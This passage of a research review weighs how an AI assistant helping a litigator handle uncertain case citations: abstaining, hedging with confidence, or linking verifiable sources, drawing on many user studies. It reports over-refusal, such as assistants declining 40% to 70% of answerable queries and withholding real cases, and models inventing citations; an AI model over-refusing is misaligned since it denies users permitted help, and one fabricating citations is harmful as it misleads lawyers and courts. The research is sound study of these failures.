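"Misleading" is too strong a word for some of these responses. A real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court did not cite it. A response with six correct citations from a list of 24, and no wrong ones, would score exactly 40 and so count as misleading. The standard prompt also told models to list the relevant citations directly, which did little to encourage abstention. The MAR is therefore good evidence that models seldom abstained, but much weaker evidence of how many cases they invented.

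The researchers then told three open models not to guess if they were uncertain of a citation, but to say they could not verify it and to explain the legal issue without inventing cases.

| Model | MAR with the original prompt | MAR with the abstention instruction | Responses that abstained after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89.8% | 69.9% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100.0% | 62.7% | 37.3% |
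| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% |

The last two figures in each row add up to 100%, so almost no response scored above 40 even with the instruction. Citation scores stayed near zero. The instruction could change whether a model named a case, but it could not add citations the model had never learned. Llama's results still improved for users, because more than a third of its responses no longer contained a citation that someone might file. Mistral hardly changed, so a developer can't assume that one sentence in a prompt will make a model abstain.

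All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the three in the instruction test are small. *NitiBench+* (2026), published in November, tested 33 models on Thai legislation and found that the best almost never cited a non-existent section from memory. Others still did, including GLM 5.3 Flash, which invented 14.9% of its citations, and a version with legal post-training, which invented 11.1%. These figures measure only whether a section exists, not whether it answers the question, and statute sections are easier to learn than the citations of millions of court decisions. The results suggest that the best current models would have fewer invented citations to withhold, but they don't show that those models could recall the cases a court relied on.

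A model may also abstain well in one area of law and badly in another. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models about the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. Every prompt let the models answer "unsure" or say that no such article existed. When asked which article covered a subject, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR, but named a wrong or non-existent article for 60% to 77% of the Saudi questions. Other questions had no correct article, so the models should have abstained. They did so on 89.3% of those about the GDPR and 50.0% of those about Saudi law.

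The test was small, with 372 responses in all and only 55 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gap between the two laws is large enough to show why one policy for all legal questions would work badly. Supplying Saudi articles would mislead people most of the time, and withholding all articles would deprive them of good answers about the GDPR.

### Correct cases withheld

Abstaining withholds useful information even when the assistant's probabilities are perfect. Of the three cases it withholds from the litigator at *k* = 10, about two are probably real, and she could have confirmed each with a quick lookup. Real systems do worse, and some decline to answer many questions they could have answered correctly.

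The assistant is also likely to withhold the cases she most needs. It will be sure of a famous decision, but she probably knows that one already. An obscure decision with nearly identical facts would help her more, and the assistant is less likely to be sure of it. Similarly, Alrajeh points out that models are least reliable on laws for which users have few other digital resources.

The scoring rule doesn't account for this because it gives every correct citation 1 point. If an obscure case is worth 5 points to her and a false one still loses 10, the cut-off falls from 0.91 to 0.67. So an assistant that ignores how useful a case would be will abstain too often on difficult questions.

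### How people react to "I don't know"

Professionals who get no answer may ask a different tool. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers from World Bank reports and abstains when those reports don't support an answer. More than 2,200 policy and development professionals in 116 countries used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 20 of them.

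At first the assistant could draw on about 50 reports and declined to answer between 40% and 70% of queries. The interviews indicated that repeated abstentions led some people to switch to other tools. One interviewee warned that if the assistant kept saying it didn't know, "I'm just going to go and use Google." The team then expanded the library to more than 4,000 reports without relaxing the standard of evidence. Abstentions fell to about 10%, and participants came to see the remaining ones as a sign of caution.

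There was no comparison group, and the larger library also gave more people the answers they wanted, so the study can't identify an acceptable rate of abstention. It does show a real risk of losing users among professionals doing their own work. If the litigator switches to an assistant that confidently supplies six citations, the first assistant's caution has not kept a false case out of her brief.

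People who keep using the assistant may misunderstand what it means when it abstains. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians who care for hospital patients. The clinicians read cases of respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged three cases alone and then six with a model that made a separate prediction for each condition.

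About half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". They used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to hide, so the model abstained far more accurately than a real system could. The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was marked for hiding.

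| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients who got a treatment they did not need | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent. Each clinician had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change.

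The litigator could make the same mistake by treating a withheld case as evidence that no authority exists, and drop a sound argument. Experience may reduce the problem, since missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used a decision support tool before, compared with 13 among the rest. But the researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

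Two other experiments tested members of the public. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people in the United States to rate 18 responses to general questions. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Giving a short reason raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when two of the 18 responses were refusals. With four refusals, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Refusals did not change people's overall rating of the system. The participants had nothing at stake, so the results are better evidence of irritation than of what a lawyer would accept in a filing.

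Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people recruited online AI advice on financial decisions. The AI abstained on two of the first six decisions for one group and on none for the other, then advised both groups on two more. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had seen the AI abstain reported less mental effort and switched to its recommendation 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% after abstentions and 73.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

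This could be encouraging for a tool whose users consider themselves experts, though these participants were not credentialed professionals. The advice was also always sound, so accepting more of it did no harm. But if one of the litigator's three remaining cases were false, accepting it more readily would be overreliance. Nahar and colleagues found no sign that refusals made a system's other answers seem more accurate, so it is unclear whether withholding some cases would make the litigator check the others less.

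Of these three experiments, only the one with clinicians tested professionals. None tested lawyers, set a deadline or asked anyone to find a reference.

### How far withholding single items meets the objections

A litigator who gets three cases, the argument and some search terms has less reason to switch tools than one who gets a refusal. Professionals who used the World Bank assistant asked for this kind of help. One wanted suggestions for narrowing a failed search, perhaps by year or place. Another called a bare "I don't know" rude and wanted ideas about where to look next.

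The assistant can also withhold part of a citation. In *LegalCiteBench*, GPT-5-mini scored 74.00 for identifying a case from an account of its facts, the best of any model, but below 2 on both citation tasks. The gap overstates how much better the model is at identifying cases than at citing them, because it is easier to score well on finding one case than on recovering a long list. Still, a model may sometimes identify the right case but not its volume and page numbers. It could then give the name and leave out the numbers, or put a placeholder for them in a draft. The name may be wrong too, but the litigator would have to look it up before she could cite the case properly.

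Withholding single items does not by itself prevent the misunderstanding that Jabbour and colleagues found, because their model also withheld individual predictions and showed the rest. The assistant should at least say that it could not confirm a case, and that this does not mean no case exists. That may not be enough, since the clinicians in the experiment had received a similar explanation. Search terms would also give the litigator a way to fill the gap herself, which the clinicians' message lacked.

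The cut-off also doesn't stop a false case when the assistant is confident in it. In Alrajeh's test, the models reported an average confidence of 0.91 in the citations that named a false article. That is the cut-off for *k* = 10, so an assistant that relied on those figures would still have supplied many of those citations.

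## The view that it should answer and say how sure it is

On this view, the assistant gives the litigator all six cases and states how likely each citation is to be correct. This way she doesn't lose real cases that the assistant doubts, and she can decide which ones to pursue. She knows whether her argument already has enough support, whether an obscure decision with matching facts justifies ten minutes on Westlaw, and how carefully she is going to check. The assistant has little of this information, so any cut-off it applies is partly a guess about her. If it gives her the probabilities, she can apply her own cut-off.

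She can also use stated confidence to decide which opinions to read. In the earlier example, cases A to F had probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40, so on average 1.14 of the six would be false. Suppose she has time to read three opinions and would spot any false case among them. If she picked three at random, an average of 0.57 false cases would remain unread. If she read D, E and F instead, which would take about the same time, an average of 0.09 would remain, about a sixth as many.

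To produce this benefit, the figures must be lower for false cases than for real ones, as well as calibrated. The six probabilities average 0.81, so an assistant that put "81%" beside every case would be perfectly calibrated, but she would still be choosing at random. Researchers call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence "discrimination", and often measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

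### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge when relevant, and should avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". It also objects to unnecessary warnings and caveats, and to answering medical or legal questions poorly out of excessive caution. It treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty. By these standards, the model would be wrong to hedge all six citations if it had good grounds for confidence in three of them. It would also be wrong to state a doubtful citation without a hedge. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

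The first version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the ranking helps show where hedging fits. Hedging makes a wrong answer less harmful, but it is still worse than not answering.

The scoring rule for withholding extends to this ranking. A plain correct citation still scores 1, a plain wrong one −*k* and no citation 0. A hedged correct citation scores *h*, which is a little less than 1 because she spends time on the doubt. A hedged wrong one scores −*w*, where *w* is smaller than *k* because she is more likely to catch it. If *p* is the probability that the citation is correct, then:

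- hedging beats withholding when *p* > *w*/(*w* + *h*)
- stating the citation plainly beats hedging when *p* > (*k* − *w*)/(*k* − *w* + 1 − *h*)

With the illustrative values *k* = 10, *h* = 0.8 and *w* = 2, the cut-offs are about 0.71 and 0.98, so the assistant should state case A plainly, hedge B, C and D, and withhold E and F. Hedging helps mainly because *w* is much smaller than *k*. If she ignored hedges, a hedged false case would do as much harm as a plain one, and the assistant would gain nothing by hedging.

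### Whether people act on a hedge

An early large experiment found that they do, to some extent. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, recruited 404 people in the United States through an online work platform. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer unaided. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses and presented as the output of a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

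One of these three groups saw answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and in the third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web, and they had no deadline.

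| Measure | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the system, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI, raised their accuracy and reduced their willingness to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no significant effect on any of the three. People who worked without the AI were the most accurate, but the AI in the study was wrong half the time.

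Random hedges raised accuracy even though they contained no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have made people warier of the whole system, since people in the first-person group were not significantly more accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) than on unhedged ones (73.6%). When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges answered correctly 33.0% of the time. The first-person group did so 52.0% of the time on hedged answers and 43.6% on unhedged ones, though this breakdown was exploratory. The same group reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others, a significant difference. The hedges may therefore have helped mainly by prompting people to check.

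The participants' comments suggest why the first-person wording was stronger. Asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. "I could not confirm that this case exists" can only be about the citation, but a lawyer could easily read "It is unclear whether *Aves v. Shah* supports this point" as a remark about unsettled law, because lawyers see such remarks every day.

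The drop in willingness to use the system matters too. One participant said the system was hard to trust because it was "very non-committal". The professionals who used the World Bank assistant reacted similarly to frequent abstentions, and some left for other tools.

### What people conclude from ordinary wording

People tend to overestimate how reliable an assistant is when it doesn't hedge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 online participants in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice exam questions or trivia. Each person saw 40 answers, most with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each was right. They had no deadline, and those judging trivia were told not to look anything up.

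The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability a model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it assigned to "true". Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC scores between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so very little of this usable warning signal reached them.

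In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. When the wording also matched the model's internal confidence, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People also trusted longer explanations more, but were no better at judging them. So if an assistant adds a paragraph on the facts and holding of an invented case, the litigator will probably find the case more convincing than if the assistant had given only a citation, and a short hedge at the start has to offset that added confidence.

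### Turning a probability into words

A model may have a good probability and still choose the wrong phrase for it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small but including GPT-5.4. The models were given simulated predictions and asked to describe how likely the outcome was, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list covered how certain the prediction itself was. The models usually chose the same phrase when given the same input, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, so a model could use a stronger phrase for a lower probability. The models did worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood, and their performance could change with the subject of the prediction, such as cancer, floods or restaurants.

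Giving the models the exact figures reduced the effect of the topic but did not fix the ordering. The models therefore seem to be weak at putting a number into words. A developer could avoid this problem by having ordinary software attach a fixed phrase to each range of probabilities, or by printing the number. Printing the number is not a complete solution, because people, including experts, often misread numbers.

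The same words can also have different effects in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models from 2024 to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strong expression, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong about 11% of the time in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and about 18% in Mandarin.

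They then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair. Each person saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose, without a deadline, whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
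| GPT-4o was wrong when it used strong wording | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| The two rates multiplied | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last row the risk of overreliance. They estimated it from two separate sets of questions and did not observe it directly. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the bilingual participants also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese users. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and people seem to discount it accordingly.

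Professionals may also overlook hedges in an assistant's answer that are common in their own writing. Lawyers, for example, routinely write "arguably" and "it appears". No one in this study was working in a professional role, so this is only a possibility, but it is a reason to test hedges on the people who will read them.

### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) reports an experiment comparing hedges based on perfect knowledge of the errors and hedges based on a model's own estimate. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person cannot see which piece the AI takes. In the experiment, 210 adults in the United Kingdom took that person's place, read the AI's message after each move and said what they would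 do next. They could accept the move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. They were not working to a deadline, and their choices did not affect the recorded game.

The AI had chosen the right piece in only about 36% of these moves. People who saw its original messages accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves and 79.0% of the right ones, so they could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A second group also saw a precise description of the piece the AI had taken. Two further groups saw the description with hedges added to some moves. For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged a move whenever the model's own estimate of its uncertainty passed a fixed level.

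The table shows how often people accepted a move, first with the description alone and then in the group with hedges.

| Type of move | Hedges placed using the correct answers | Hedges placed by the model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and hedged | 59% → 34% | 57% → 41% |
| Right but hedged | None | 87% → 49% |
| Wrong and not hedged | 51% → 37% | 56% → 62% |
| Right and not hedged | 79% → 74% | 69% → 72% |

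The fall from 59% to 34% was statistically significant (p = 0.014 after correction for multiple tests), but the small drop for right moves in the same column was not. In the second column, the fall from 57% to 41% was not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers did not test the fall from 87% to 49% separately, but across all right moves, hedged or not, acceptance fell by 18.4 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.09). They reported no test for the rise from 56% to 62%, which is small enough to be chance.

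The comparison between the two hedged groups is firmer. People accepted right moves more often than wrong ones by 37.3 percentage points with the accurately placed hedges and by 10.0 points with the model's own, a significant difference. In the group that saw only the description, the gap was 21.5 points. The model's hedges therefore didn't help people tell right moves from wrong ones, and may have made them worse at it.

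The model's hedges barely separated wrong moves from right ones. Of the 42 moves it hedged, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, so hedging at random would have done nearly as well. On the moves in this study, the model's confidence in its chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence about hedges that carry almost no information, but weaker evidence about a system with a moderately good signal.

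Poelitz and colleagues also found a likely reason for the poor signal. When they gave models a board with many pieces similar to the target, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. A model often switched to a similar piece and was almost as confident in it. Case citations may pose the same problem, because many decisions have similar names and facts.

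Random hedges made people more accurate in the medical experiment, yet nearly random hedges did not help here. The two tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a lot that the people answering medical questions could search the web. A hedge in the wrong place still led some of them to check and find the right answer. The people judging puzzle moves had only the message. They could say they would ask for verification, but they never saw the result. A misplaced hedge harms the litigator less than one might expect from the 87% to 49% figure, because she can look up a real case and keep it, though checking still takes up some of her two hours.

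Even without a hedge, the description of the piece, which let people see what the AI had done, cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78.3% to 57.1% and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged. Adding accurately placed hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by about the same amount again, to 36.4%, but no real system could place hedges so well.

The two experiments show no clear sign so far that people trust an assistant's other answers more when it casts doubt on some, though neither was designed mainly to look for this. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges were more careful with the AI's unhedged wrong answers than people who saw no hedges. In the puzzle experiment, one group accepted unhedged wrong moves less often and the other accepted them more often.

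### How models hedge when nobody asks them to

In most of these experiments, the researchers controlled the hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (November 2026) looked at how models hedge when they haven't been told to. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question in full and with its main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

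The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, a statistically significant difference. But hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 for telling wrong answers from right ones. The score is low mainly because, if you drew one right answer and one wrong answer at random, about 70% of the time both would be hedged or neither would.

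When questions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest. The error rate among attempted answers was 52.0%, up from 39.1% for complete questions, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge did not rise significantly (from 22.3% to 27.3%). The models stated what they had assumed or mentioned that something was missing in only 5.7% of their attempted answers to incomplete questions. Lawyers in a hurry also leave things out. A request for "the *Singh* case on translation errors" could fit several decisions, and a model may pick one without mentioning the others.

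At first, the two researchers who scored the answers agreed only moderately on which ones were hedged, and they had to reread their definitions and score the answers again. Someone reading quickly would probably miss some hedges too.

These results need some caution. The models were told to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and half of the questions were deliberately incomplete. Sadi and colleagues also tested no proprietary models, which are the ones most professionals use. In the puzzle study, which did test proprietary models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged less than 1% of the time and, when they saw the board as an image, asked for clarification on 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions. Neither study tested Claude, so they can't show how well Anthropic's guidelines work in practice.

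### What an expert can learn from a hedge

How much the litigator should change her mind about a citation depends on how much more often the assistant hedges false citations than real ones:

odds that a hedged citation is false = odds before the hedge × (share of false citations hedged / share of real citations hedged)

Suppose 6.57% of an assistant's citations are false, the GPT-5.1 rate, and it hedges on 24.7% of the false citations and 11.1% of the true ones, the rates Sadi and colleagues measured. A hedged citation would then have a 13.5% chance of being false, and an unhedged one 5.6%. This would help a lawyer somewhat in deciding what to read first, but if she read only the hedged citations, she would find only about a quarter of the false ones. The exact figures would differ for case law, because the hedging rates come from general knowledge questions.

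If the assistant hedges everything, the ratio is 1, and the hedges are no more useful to her than a standing notice. She may also learn to skip them and then miss one that matters. One participant in the medical experiment suspected that the AI hedged "to absolve it of responsibility", and a professional who sees the same caveat on every answer may well suspect the same.

A hedge placed almost at random also carries little information, but it can look useful in an experiment. In the studies that tested hedges against right and wrong answers, the AI was wrong between about a third and two-thirds of the time. Anything that makes people more suspicious is likely to prevent errors when half of the answers are wrong, but when 93% of the citations are right, general suspicion mostly leads the litigator to check real cases.

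A hedge helps the litigator most when the AI hedges much more often on false citations than on real ones and she can act on it. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed an AI's confidence scores but made no better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The litigator is better placed because she can check citations in a database that doesn't share the model's gaps.

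The closest test of this view with professionals is the trial that gave physicians traffic-light ratings beside ChatGPT's recommendations. The trial supports item-by-item confidence ratings more than it supports phrases such as "I'm not sure", because the ratings did not come from ChatGPT's own wording. No one has yet run a comparable trial with lawyers checking citations on a deadline.

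## The view that it should supply sources and steps for checking

A confidence figure can help the litigator decide which case to doubt, but she can't cite a case just because it is 85% likely to exist. She has to find the opinion and read it. On this view, the assistant should make that as quick as possible by giving her a link to the opinion, the passage that supports her point, or exact instructions for finding them, since an expert can judge a passage quickly once she has it.

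The form of a reference affects how long it takes to check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a study of AI answers about rare diseases, estimates that a medical reference with only an author and year takes 2 to 5 minutes to check by hand. Someone has to search for the paper, choose among similar ones and confirm that the right one supports the claim. Software can look up a PubMed identifier, the number a US government database assigns to each medical paper, in under ten seconds. That lookup shows only that the paper exists, so it saves less time than these figures suggest, because someone still has to confirm that the paper supports the claim.

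In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of a drug recommendation tool, every physician said a trusted reference is useful when a recommendation draws on a new medical trend or a recent guideline. Without one, they would have to vet the tool's "opinion" themselves.

### What each kind of source can establish

| What the assistant supplies | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
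| A link that the system has opened | The page exists and the system could read it | Whether the page supports the claim |
| A reference recalled from memory | Nothing until someone looks it up | Whether the source exists at all |
| A quoted passage with its location | The source's exact words, if software copied them from the source | Whether the rest of the opinion limits the passage, or a later court rejected it |
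| An instruction, such as "search this party name in this court's docket" | Nothing until someone follows it, and then whether the case is in that database | Whether a case missing from the database exists elsewhere |

A link the assistant has opened can look identical to one it has recalled. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial models and research agents invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The research agents, which are supposed to search before they answer, had the highest rates. The paper suggests letting a system print only the addresses of pages it has visited. The connection to CourtListener makes that practical for much US case law, and O'Diah (2026), in *CourtListener is now available inside Claude*, reports that the connection also covers federal court records. The label "opened"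 should come from the software's log of what it retrieved, since a model could write the word beside a case it has only recalled. Asking a model without a search tool for citations can also lead it to invent more of them.

A real link doesn't show that the source supports the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 questions from online expert forums, including medical and legal ones. The researchers retrieved the cited pages and had another model compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model.

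The models that chose better sources did not always represent them more accurately. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question, only 8.0% of the time, but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. These figures depend on one small model's ratings, although those ratings closely matched human reviewers' on samples. Seo and colleagues also could not retrieve about four in ten of the web addresses. The rate may differ for court opinions, but the litigator clearly can't treat a working link as proof that a case supports her argument.

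A quoted passage helps more because she can compare its words with her own sentence, but the passage must come from the source itself. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it a sentence about lawyers' duties that does not appear in the opinion. Ordinary software can prevent this by copying the passage from the source or checking that its exact words appear there.

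The assistant could instead ask a second model whether the passage supports the claim, but Verma's results suggest that she shouldn't rely on the answer. He altered real citations and gave 14 model configurations the citing paragraph and the text of the cited case or page. The models caught at least 93% of citations that pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught between 37% and 61% in court opinions. They tended to accept a page because it was on the same topic. Models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. GPT-4o, which caught the most wrong pages in opinions, rejected 35% of the valid citations. Newer models may do better, but she can judge the passage herself if the assistant displays it.

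Search instructions are useful when the assistant can't reach the record, for instance because of a paywall, and they should name a database likely to hold the case. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of a citation checker that uses CourtListener, in which real cases with only a Westlaw number produced the same warning as cases the reviewer had made up. An instruction to look up a Westlaw number on CourtListener would therefore produce many false alarms. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026) points out that people without a subscription can't verify Westlaw numbers, and proposes that trial courts adopt the appeals courts' rule that lawyers file copies of the unpublished cases they cite.

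### Explanations raise reliance and sources lower it

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations separately on 308 adults in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and was shown a fictional AI system's answer to each. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they had no deadline.

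| Share of people who gave the AI's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as a good signal should. But when people got both, they followed wrong answers almost as often as when they got neither. Assistants usually supply an explanation, so the last column is closest to ordinary use. The litigator might do better with a link and a passage alone than with the same link under a persuasive paragraph about the case.

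People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One answered "yes" to the Brazil question but then put the populations at about 213 million and 430 million, which is roughly half. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. An assistant could still show the user a conflict, such as a case name that doesn't match its volume and page number, instead of quietly choosing one version.

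### The whole document, a few passages or a model's help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check an AI's work. They asked 162 members of the public in the United States, who had no deadline, to judge 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, a second saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant, and a third saw another model's explanation.

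| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Trust in the AI's answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The estimates in the fourth row follow from the two rows above. If *x* is the share of wrong answers that people caught, and 30% of the answers were wrong, then:

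share judged correctly − share accepted = 0.6*x* − 0.3

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but there was a large difference on the AI's wrong answers, which matter most. People with the model's explanation were fastest and trusted the AI most, but they missed more than half of its errors, significantly more than either of the other groups. People with the passages took about 28% less time with no apparent loss in catching errors, though they also rejected more correct answers.

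Irons and colleagues put the model's explanations at an unfair disadvantage. They instructed the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The experiment therefore tested a helper that usually argued for the answer, and a neutral one might do less harm. The experiment is still a good reason not to count an assistant's own defence of a citation as a source.

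For answers that summarised or listed several points, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with passages, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A court's holding often depends on reasoning spread over several pages, so the assistant should give the litigator the passage for speed and a link to the full opinion for context.

### Researchers with 20 minutes

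Only one of these experiments combined professionals, detailed evidence and limited time. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that breaks an AI's answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. The system also marks unsupported claims and any points in the papers that the answer left out. The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, and all but two had a master's degree or a doctorate.

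Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that an AI had written about four papers on exploring Mars. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an ordinary interface that displayed the source text when they clicked on a highlighted part of an answer. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft.

Participants trusted the AI significantly less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than with the ordinary interface (4.22), but they did not edit the draft more. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's wording remained, from 0 for a complete rewrite to 1 for no changes. Reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary interface, not a significant difference. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

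More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and reported spending less time checking and revising than they otherwise would have. Another had not read any of the papers and thought the AI's material was close enough to finish the task.

These remarks fit the worry about deadlines, but the experiment can't show how much time pressure mattered, because everyone had the same guidance and the system was slow. The measure of reliance is also crude, since a researcher who checked every claim, found them all correct and changed nothing would score the same as one who checked nothing. Both interfaces supplied sources, so the result concerns the value of more detailed evidence, not of evidence in general. The experiment does show that an assistant can make experts more suspicious without changing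 what they hand in.

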